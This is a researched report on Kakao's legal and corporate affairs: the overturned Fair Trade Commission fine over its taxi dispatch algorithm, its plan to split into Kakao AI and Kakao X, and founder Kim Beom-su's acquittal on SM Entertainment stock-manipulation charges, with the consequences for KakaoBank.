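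The Fair Trade Commission fined Kakao Mobility 27.1 billion won after finding that its algorithm offered rides to Kakao T Blue drivers first and left other drivers with less profitable trips of under a kilometre. The company answered that it chose drivers who were likely to accept so that passengers would get a taxi quickly. If the nearest driver is two minutes away but accepts only one offer in five, while another is four minutes away and accepts nine in ten, asking the nearer driver first will usually waste time. Kakao T Blue drivers did not see the destination before accepting, so they had less reason to turn down a ride, and they received more offers because they accepted more often.

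The Seoul High Court cancelled the fine and the accompanying orders on 22 May 2025 (Lee, 2025, *Kakao Mobility defeats self-preferencing allegations in appellate court ruling*). Jeon and colleagues read the judgment as accepting the company's explanation and finding no intent to favour one group. According to Kim & Chang, the law firm that won the case, the judges held that the two groups of drivers worked on such different terms that treating them differently was not discrimination. They also found the commission's figures on lost income unreliable because other factors could have affected them.

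The ruling does not settle whether the algorithm met the charter's standard. The charter concerns results, and a rule based on acceptance rates can send franchise drivers more work without mentioning the franchise or anyone intending that result. Kakao Mobility also decided which drivers could see destinations, so it helped create the difference in behaviour that the algorithm then rewarded. But passengers benefit from a quick match, and a driver who refuses most short trips has a weak claim to an equal share of offers. The charter does not define bias, so both sides could cite it.

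Drivers could not easily check the company's explanation either. The charter promises to explain algorithms only "to the extent that it does not compromise corporate competitiveness". That exception could cover almost everything a driver would want to know about a dispatch formula.

The commission appealed, and the case was still before the Supreme Court on 30 November 2026, according to the newspaper Etoday. A second case was pending at the Seoul High Court over the commission's finding that Kakao Mobility had demanded confidential, real-time business data from four rival taxi franchises and cut off ordinary ride requests to the drivers of those that refused. *'Call Blocking' Abuse*, in The Asia Business Daily, reports that the commission announced a fine of 72.4 billion won in October 2024, but Jeon and colleagues give the amount imposed as 15.1 billion. If the commission's findings are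 right, this conduct is harder to reconcile with the charter, because drivers lost work over a dispute between companies rather than over how they responded to passengers.

### Splitting Kakao in two

On 21 August 2026 Kakao's board approved a plan to split the company. Kakao AI would take KakaoTalk, advertising, shopping and AI services, under Kakao's chief executive, Chung Shin-a. Kakao X would hold the finance, content and taxi businesses, including SM Entertainment, and invest in new ones under Kim Do-young, who runs Kakao's investment arm. The details come from 정 (2026), in *카카오, 카카오AI와 카카오X로 인적 분할⋯김범수 "AI 시대 성장 구조 재설계" [상보]*.

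Brokers valued Kakao's businesses separately at a total of 34.2 trillion won, while its stock market value had averaged 16.8 trillion over three months. Kakao bases its argument for the split on this gap, believing that investors will pay more for two companies with clear purposes. Investors were not convinced at first. *Kakao spin-off plan faces lingering investor distrust* (Nam, 2026) reports that the shares fell by more than 7 per cent after the announcement, wiping out 1.8 trillion won. One reason for caution is that companies holding stakes in other listed firms often trade below the value of those stakes, so the discount could move to Kakao X rather than disappear.

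Kakao AI would also still resemble the present KakaoTalk business if it met its own targets. Kakao wants the AI company's revenue to grow about 17 per cent a year, from 2.7 trillion won in 2025 to more than 6 trillion in 2030. It expects just over 1 trillion of that to come from AI. Most of the revenue would still come from other sources, though AI might help the company sell more advertising and goods.

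In November Kakao postponed the split from 1 January to 1 February 2027 because the stock exchange's review was taking longer than planned. It also assigned another 263.6 billion won in cash to Kakao AI. Under the revised ratio, an owner of 100 Kakao shares would have about 39 in Kakao AI and 61 in Kakao X, according to 정 (2026), in *[IT돋보기] 카카오 인적분할 내년 2월로⋯1500억원 규모 자사주는 조기 소각*.

Kim's percentage stake would be the same in both companies. In some Korean splits, founders have then exchanged their shares in one company for new shares in the other, turning the latter into a holding company that they control more tightly. Kakao's finance chief told shareholders in September that the company planned neither such an exchange nor a holding company (정, 2026, *인적분할로 AI 기업 확립, 2030년 매출 6조"⋯160만명 소액주주 달래기 나선 카카오*). If Kakao keeps to that, the split alone will not strengthen Kim's control.

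Shareholders vote on the plan on 15 January 2027. Approval requires two thirds of the votes present and at least a third of all shares. Small shareholders own 64.83 per cent of Kakao, but many may not vote. If 60 per cent of shares take part and Kim and K Cube still have about 23.8 per cent, the plan needs another 16.2 percentage points from the remaining 36.2, or about 45 per cent of the other votes. If the regulator's ban on K Cube's voting had stood and covered this decision, the plan would have needed about 55 per cent. The court ruling against the ban may therefore matter more to this vote than it did to the vote on notice periods.

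Kim has publicly backed the plan. In August he said that the AI era demanded a different order of agility and that two "engines" would give Kakao a new structure for growth. After the appeal court acquitted him on 20 November, he told reporters, "Now is the time for bold structural changes" (Lee, 2026, *Founder's acquittal expected to accelerate Kakao's restructuring*). He said AI was reshaping industries and daily life, so Kakao had to find new ways to grow. He did not mention the ethics charter in either statement. He promised to do all he could as founder but did not name a post he would take in either company.

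## The SM Entertainment takeover and the criminal case

Less than a year after Kim gave up Kakao's chairmanship, the group began competing with HYBE, the agency behind the boy band BTS, for control of SM Entertainment, which pioneered K-pop. Kakao won control of SM in March 2023, but prosecutors later charged Kim over SM shares bought on the stock exchange that February.

### Why Kakao wanted SM

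SM managed groups such as Girls' Generation, EXO and aespa, and had a fifth of the Korean market for managing entertainers, according to *Why SM emerged as hot battlefield between HYBE, Kakao* (Lee, 2023). SM's founder, Lee Soo-man, had put his controlling stake up for sale in 2022. Kakao already ran a music streaming service and apps for online comics and novels, and SM's songs and performers would give it more to sell through those services.

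Kakao also had a defensive reason to buy SM. HYBE and SM each ran an online fan community, and together the two would have more than 90 per cent of that market worldwide. Naver, Kakao's main Korean competitor, owned 49 per cent of the HYBE unit that ran Weverse, HYBE's fan platform. If HYBE bought SM, Kakao would face a dominant platform that Naver partly owned.

### HYBE's offer at 120,000 won

SM's managers preferred Kakao. They had fallen out with Lee Soo-man after an activist fund, Align Partners, challenged SM's dealings with his private companies. On 7 February 2023 SM agreed to issue Kakao new shares and convertible bonds, which Kakao could exchange for shares. Kakao would pay about 220 billion won for a 9.05 per cent stake. Kakao Entertainment, the group's content subsidiary, would also distribute SM's music worldwide (Cooke, 2023, *Kakao issues statement in ongoing war of words with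 Hybe*). SM Entertainment (2023) called this an equal partnership. On 8 February Lee asked a court to block the issue, which would reduce his percentage stake.

On 10 February Lee Soo-man then agreed to sell 14.8 per cent of SM to HYBE for 422.8 billion won, or 120,000 won a share. HYBE also made a tender offer, open until 1 March, to buy up to another 25 per cent from other shareholders at the same price. The two purchases would have given HYBE about 40 per cent of SM for 1.1 trillion won.

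HYBE's tender offer for SM shares was fixed at 120,000 won per share, so it could work only while the shares traded below that price. A shareholder who could get 123,000 won on the exchange had no reason to accept HYBE's offer. SM's shares first closed above the offer price on 15 February and mostly stayed above it.

| Date in 2023 | SM share price, in won | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 9 February | About 98,000 at the close | Last trading day before HYBE's offer |
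| 15 February | Above 120,000 at the close | First close above HYBE's offer |
| 16 February | 133,600 at its high | An unnamed investor buys 2.9 per cent of SM |
| 27 February | 120,300 at the close | Kakao vows to resist HYBE |
| 28 February | 127,600 at the close | An unnamed investor buys 4.56 per cent |
| 7 March | 149,700 at the close | Kakao opens its offer at 150,000 won |
| 8 March | 153,500 in early trading | Investors wait for HYBE's reply |

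The 9 February price is calculated from HYBE's 22 per cent premium, and Cha of the business news service KED Global reported the 27 February close.

On 28 February, the last trading day of HYBE's offer, SM's share price briefly fell below 120,000 won. A buyer then spent 134 billion won on the 4.56 per cent stake, and the price recovered, according to KED Global's *HYBE loses 1st battle against Kakao for SM Entertainment* (2023). The 2.9 per cent stake bought on 16 February had cost 84.9 billion won. SM had about 23.8 million shares, so each buyer paid an average of about 123,000 won a share.

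Market sources suspected that a single investor with Kakao's support had made both purchases. An investor holding 7.46 per cent would have had to disclose the stake within five days of passing 5 per cent. HYBE asked the Financial Supervisory Service, which polices the markets, to investigate.

HYBE's offer brought in only 0.98 per cent of SM. KED Global's *HYBE barely ups SM stake in tender offer amid tensions with Kakao* (2023) reported that Galaxia SM was the only institution to sell, and that small investors sold four shares between them. The National Pension Service had sold half of its SM shares on the market instead.

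### Kakao's offer at 150,000 won

On 3 March the court blocked the sale of the 9.05 per cent stake to Kakao. It accepted Lee Soo-man's argument that SM did not need the money, and said the deal could be seen as an attempt to weaken his control. Kakao and Kakao Entertainment still held 4.9 per cent of SM, bought on the exchange. They could keep that stake and negotiate with HYBE, which had nearly 16 per cent, or bid openly for control. Kakao Entertainment had recently raised about 900 billion won from the sovereign wealth funds of Saudi Arabia and Singapore, so it could afford an open bid.

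From 7 March Kakao offered 150,000 won a share, a quarter more than HYBE, for another 35 per cent of SM. The next morning SM's shares traded above Kakao's offer too, according to Asia Business Daily's *"It Has to Be SM"... Kim Beom-su vs Bang Si-hyuk*. The same paper's *Hive, Will It Counter by Raising the Tender Offer to 160,000 Won?* reported that many investors expected HYBE to raise its price, though analysts doubted that it could justify more than 160,000 won.

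HYBE gave up its bid for control and offered its SM shares to Kakao. It would have received 563.6 billion won if Kakao had bought them all, according to KED Global's *HYBE accepts Kakao’s tender offer to exit SM Entertainment*. HYBE had bought the shares at 120,000 won each, so its gain would have been about 113 billion won.

Kakao's offer closed on 26 March. Kakao and Kakao Entertainment bought 8,333,641 shares for about 1.25 trillion won, 250 billion won more than the same shares would have cost at HYBE's price. The purchase raised their combined holding to 39.87 per cent (20.76 per cent for Kakao and 19.11 per cent for Kakao Entertainment).

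### The charge and the investigation

Prosecutors alleged that Kakao had spent about 240 billion won on SM shares on 16, 17, 27 and 28 February to hold the price above 120,000 won and defeat HYBE's offer. They counted more than 300 transactions, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Kakao founder acquitted of stock manipulation charges in bidding war against HYBE*. They also alleged that Kakao had conspired with One Asia Partners, a private equity firm linked to the group.

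Kim allegedly approved the plan. According to *Kim Beom-soo of Kakao Corporation Acquitted in First Trial* (Jang, 2025), prosecutors argued that he knew of it in advance as the group's top decision-maker, and that his executives then raised the money and made the purchases.

| Date | Step in the case |
|---|---|
| October 2023 | Authorities arrest Bae Jae-hyun, Kakao's chief investment officer; investigators question Kim from 23 October into the next morning |
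| 23 July 2024 | Authorities arrest Kim |
| 8 August 2024 | Prosecutors indict him |
| 11 September 2024 | The trial opens |
| 31 October 2024 | The court releases Kim on bail after 100 days in custody |
| 21 October 2025 | Seoul Southern District Court acquits him |
| 28 October 2025 | Prosecutors appeal |
| 20 November 2026 | Seoul High Court upholds the acquittal |
| 27 November 2026 | Prosecutors decide not to appeal to the Supreme Court |

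Most of these dates come from 정. Some reports, including Lee's on Kakao's restructuring, wrongly date the indictment to 2023. Prosecutors justified holding Kim before trial by citing substantial evidence against him and the risk that he would destroy evidence or flee, according to *Trial of founder of one of South Korea’s biggest internet firms* (Lee, 2024).

### Ordinary buying and manipulation

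Article 176 of Korea's Capital Markets Act bans stock price manipulation. The Supreme Court of Korea has said the Act's rules on unfair trading ban conduct that damages the way markets set prices, undermines trust in markets and harms investors. But any large purchase can raise a share price, even if the investor only wants the shares, so the prosecutors had to show that Kakao's side meant to fix the price artificially.

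The way someone places orders can be evidence of that aim. If sellers are offering 1,000 shares at each of 120,000, 120,500 and 121,000 won, a patient buyer takes the cheapest lot, or bids a little lower and waits. A manipulator may take all three lots at once so that the next trade happens at a higher price, bid more than the market requires, or trade just before the close to set the day's final price. Manipulators may also arrange trades with another party in advance or place bids they don't intend to complete. Both methods appear in the charges in an unrelated case that the Supreme Court of Korea (2026) decided in May.

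This evidence is harder to interpret in a takeover, because a bidder in a hurry may also buy several lots at once, and it gains if a rival's offer fails. Kakao could have wanted the shares for their own sake and still welcomed the effect on HYBE.

### The evidence at trial

The trial court acquitted Kim after examining the trades, what Kakao's executives had said to one another, and the testimony of a former executive.

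The judges found that the timing of Kakao's orders, the intervals between them and the proportions of different order types were unlike those of typical manipulation. They accepted that Kakao had bought the shares to own them. Financial News' *Background to Kim Beom-soo's Acquittal* (2025) reports their reasoning that waiting for HYBE's offer to end might have cost Kakao more rather than less, because many investors expected SM's price to keep rising afterward.

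The price did rise, although Kakao's own bid was a large part of the reason. A stronger point for the defence is that SM had closed above HYBE's offer of 120,000 won on 15 February, the day before the first purchases in the charge, so Kakao did not initially need to push the price past it. The large purchase on 28 February is harder to defend, because the price had dropped below 120,000 won beforehand and shareholders who had accepted HYBE's offer could still withdraw. But the court held that an effect on the price was not enough to prove manipulation. Choi, in *Kim Beom-su Acquitted in Stock Manipulation Case Involving SM Entertainment Acquisition*, quotes the judges as saying that the charge required "deceptive methods", which the prosecutors had not proved.

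The court also doubted that Kakao had needed to acquire SM at all. Its doubt makes more sense for February, when Kakao still had an agreement to buy 9.05 per cent of SM and could hope to work with the company without controlling it. That agreement collapsed only after the purchases covered by the charge. The doubt is surprising in light of the 1.25 trillion won Kakao spent in March and the threat from a combined fan platform.

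Prosecutors alleged that Kim had told an investment meeting to acquire SM "peacefully". They said colleagues had told him about lawful ways to compete, but he had rejected those options. They took "peacefully" to mean a covert takeover through the stock market. The judges noted that nobody at the meeting remembered the remark. They said that if Kim made it, he probably meant that Kakao should negotiate with HYBE, since he had shown little enthusiasm for taking control of SM.

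Both sides agreed that Kim had opposed an open contest. The prosecutors argued that he preferred a secret one, but he could also have wanted no contest at all. The remark alone does not show which he meant, so the prosecutors needed other evidence that he knew of a plan to manipulate the price.

The prosecutors relied on recorded calls and on messages between people at Kakao. The judges examined conversations between Bae and Kang Ho-jung, Kakao's former head of investment strategy, and found no proof that the two men meant to obstruct HYBE's offer or raise the price artificially.

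The main evidence of a conspiracy with One Asia was the testimony of Lee Jun-ho, who had led investment strategy at Kakao Entertainment. According to Choi, Lee said he had overheard Kim, Bae and One Asia's head, Ji Chang-bae, talking on a speakerphone. The court found the content and context of this account unusual and did not believe it. It also found a contradiction in Lee's claim that Kakao had manipulated the price but Kakao Entertainment, his own employer, had not.

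The judges were especially concerned about how investigators had obtained the testimony. Lee Jun-ho changed his account to support the charges while under investigation in a separate matter and facing repeated requests for his arrest, according to 최 (2026), in *'SM 시세조종' 김범수 무죄 확정…공소청 '상고 포기'[상보]*. He later applied for leniency under a scheme for people who report their own offences, and prosecutors did not charge him. The court concluded he had a clear motive to say what investigators wanted to hear. It warned that such pressure can distort the truth and said investigators should avoid it, whoever runs a case.

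### The appeal

The prosecutors argued on appeal that the trial court had misread the facts and the law and given too little weight to the calls and messages. At the closing hearing on 23 September 2026, they again asked for 15 years in prison and a fine of 500 million won for Kim (Lee, 2026, *15-year prison term sought for Kakao founder in SM stock case*). They sought 12 years for Bae, nine for Kim Sung-soo, the former chief executive of Kakao Entertainment, and seven for Hong Eun-taek, a former chief executive of Kakao. They also sought 500 million won from each of the two companies.

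Kim told the court that he had clearly opposed buying more SM shares to compete openly with HYBE, and had only advised his colleagues to negotiate peacefully. He said he had never ordered anything illegal and that, two years after his indictment, he had still seen no specific evidence of when, where or to whom he had supposedly given such an order. *항소심서도 '징역 15년 구형' 김범수 "불법 지시한 적 없어" 호소⋯11월 20일 선고* (정, 2026) also quotes him as asking the judges to consider the political situation at the time.

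Kim's account matches the trial court's interpretation of his position in February. Kakao openly competed for SM in March, but by then a court had blocked the two companies' agreement, and Kakao had lost the stake it might have used in negotiations.

The High Court dismissed the appeal on 20 November and set out a broader rule than the trial court had. It said that a company or its competitor may buy shares on the exchange in the usual way to build a friendly stake during a tender offer or hostile takeover, and that punishing every purchase that could affect the price would extend criminal liability without limit. The judges looked for three kinds of suspicious order: buying at needlessly high prices, using up the shares on offer, and trading to influence the closing price. They found that Kakao's purchases fit none of these types, according to 정 (2026), in *'2심 무죄' 사법 리스크 덜어낸 카카오⋯김범수 "새로운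 도전 힘 보탤 것" [종합]*.

### What the acquittal settled

A week later, after reviewing both judgments, the prosecutors decided not to appeal to the Supreme Court, according to The Korea Times' *Kakao founder's acquittal finalized as prosecutors decide not to appeal* (2026). The decision finalized the acquittals of Kim, Kakao, Kakao Entertainment and the Kakao executives on trial with him. The trial court had also acquitted One Asia's president, Kim Tae-young, and found insufficient proof that the firm had colluded with Kakao.

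The courts found that prosecutors had not proved artificial manipulation or a conspiracy to carry it out. They did not rule out that the purchases affected SM's price, or that HYBE's offer would have succeeded without them. After the first verdict, Kakao said the ruling confirmed that the suspicions were "unfounded", a stronger claim than the court's finding.

A High Court judgment now allows companies in a takeover contest to make ordinary share purchases during a rival's tender offer. But the Supreme Court never considered that judgment and could take a stricter view in a later case.

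### The risk to KakaoBank

A conviction could have led Kakao to lose control of KakaoBank, the country's leading internet bank. Kakao was its largest shareholder, with 27.16 per cent in June 2025. According to Asia Business Daily's *Free from the Shadow of Stock Price Manipulation*, a non-financial company that owns more than 10 per cent of an internet bank must not have received a fine or heavier penalty for certain offences in the past five years.

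The danger came mainly from the charge against Kakao itself. Korean law can hold a company criminally liable for offences its executives or employees commit in the course of their work, so a conviction of Bae or another executive might have led to a fine for Kakao. The 500 million won prosecutors sought would have been small for a company of its size. But if regulators had then made Kakao cut its stake in KakaoBank to 10 per cent, it would have had to sell nearly two thirds of its shares in the bank.

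Music Business Worldwide says Kakao would have had to sell, while 정 says only that a fine could have raised questions about its eligibility as a major shareholder. Kakao's shares rose about 5 per cent on the day of the first acquittal, according to The Star's *South Korean court clears Kakao founder of stock manipulation charges* (2025).

The uncertainty had also made it harder for KakaoBank to expand. After the appeal verdict, 박 (2026), in *카카오뱅크, 대주주 적격성 부담 덜었다…카드·증권업 M&A '재점화'*, reported that the bank was considering a move into credit cards and securities, and that the ruling had eased the concerns about its largest shareholder that hindered further acquisitions.
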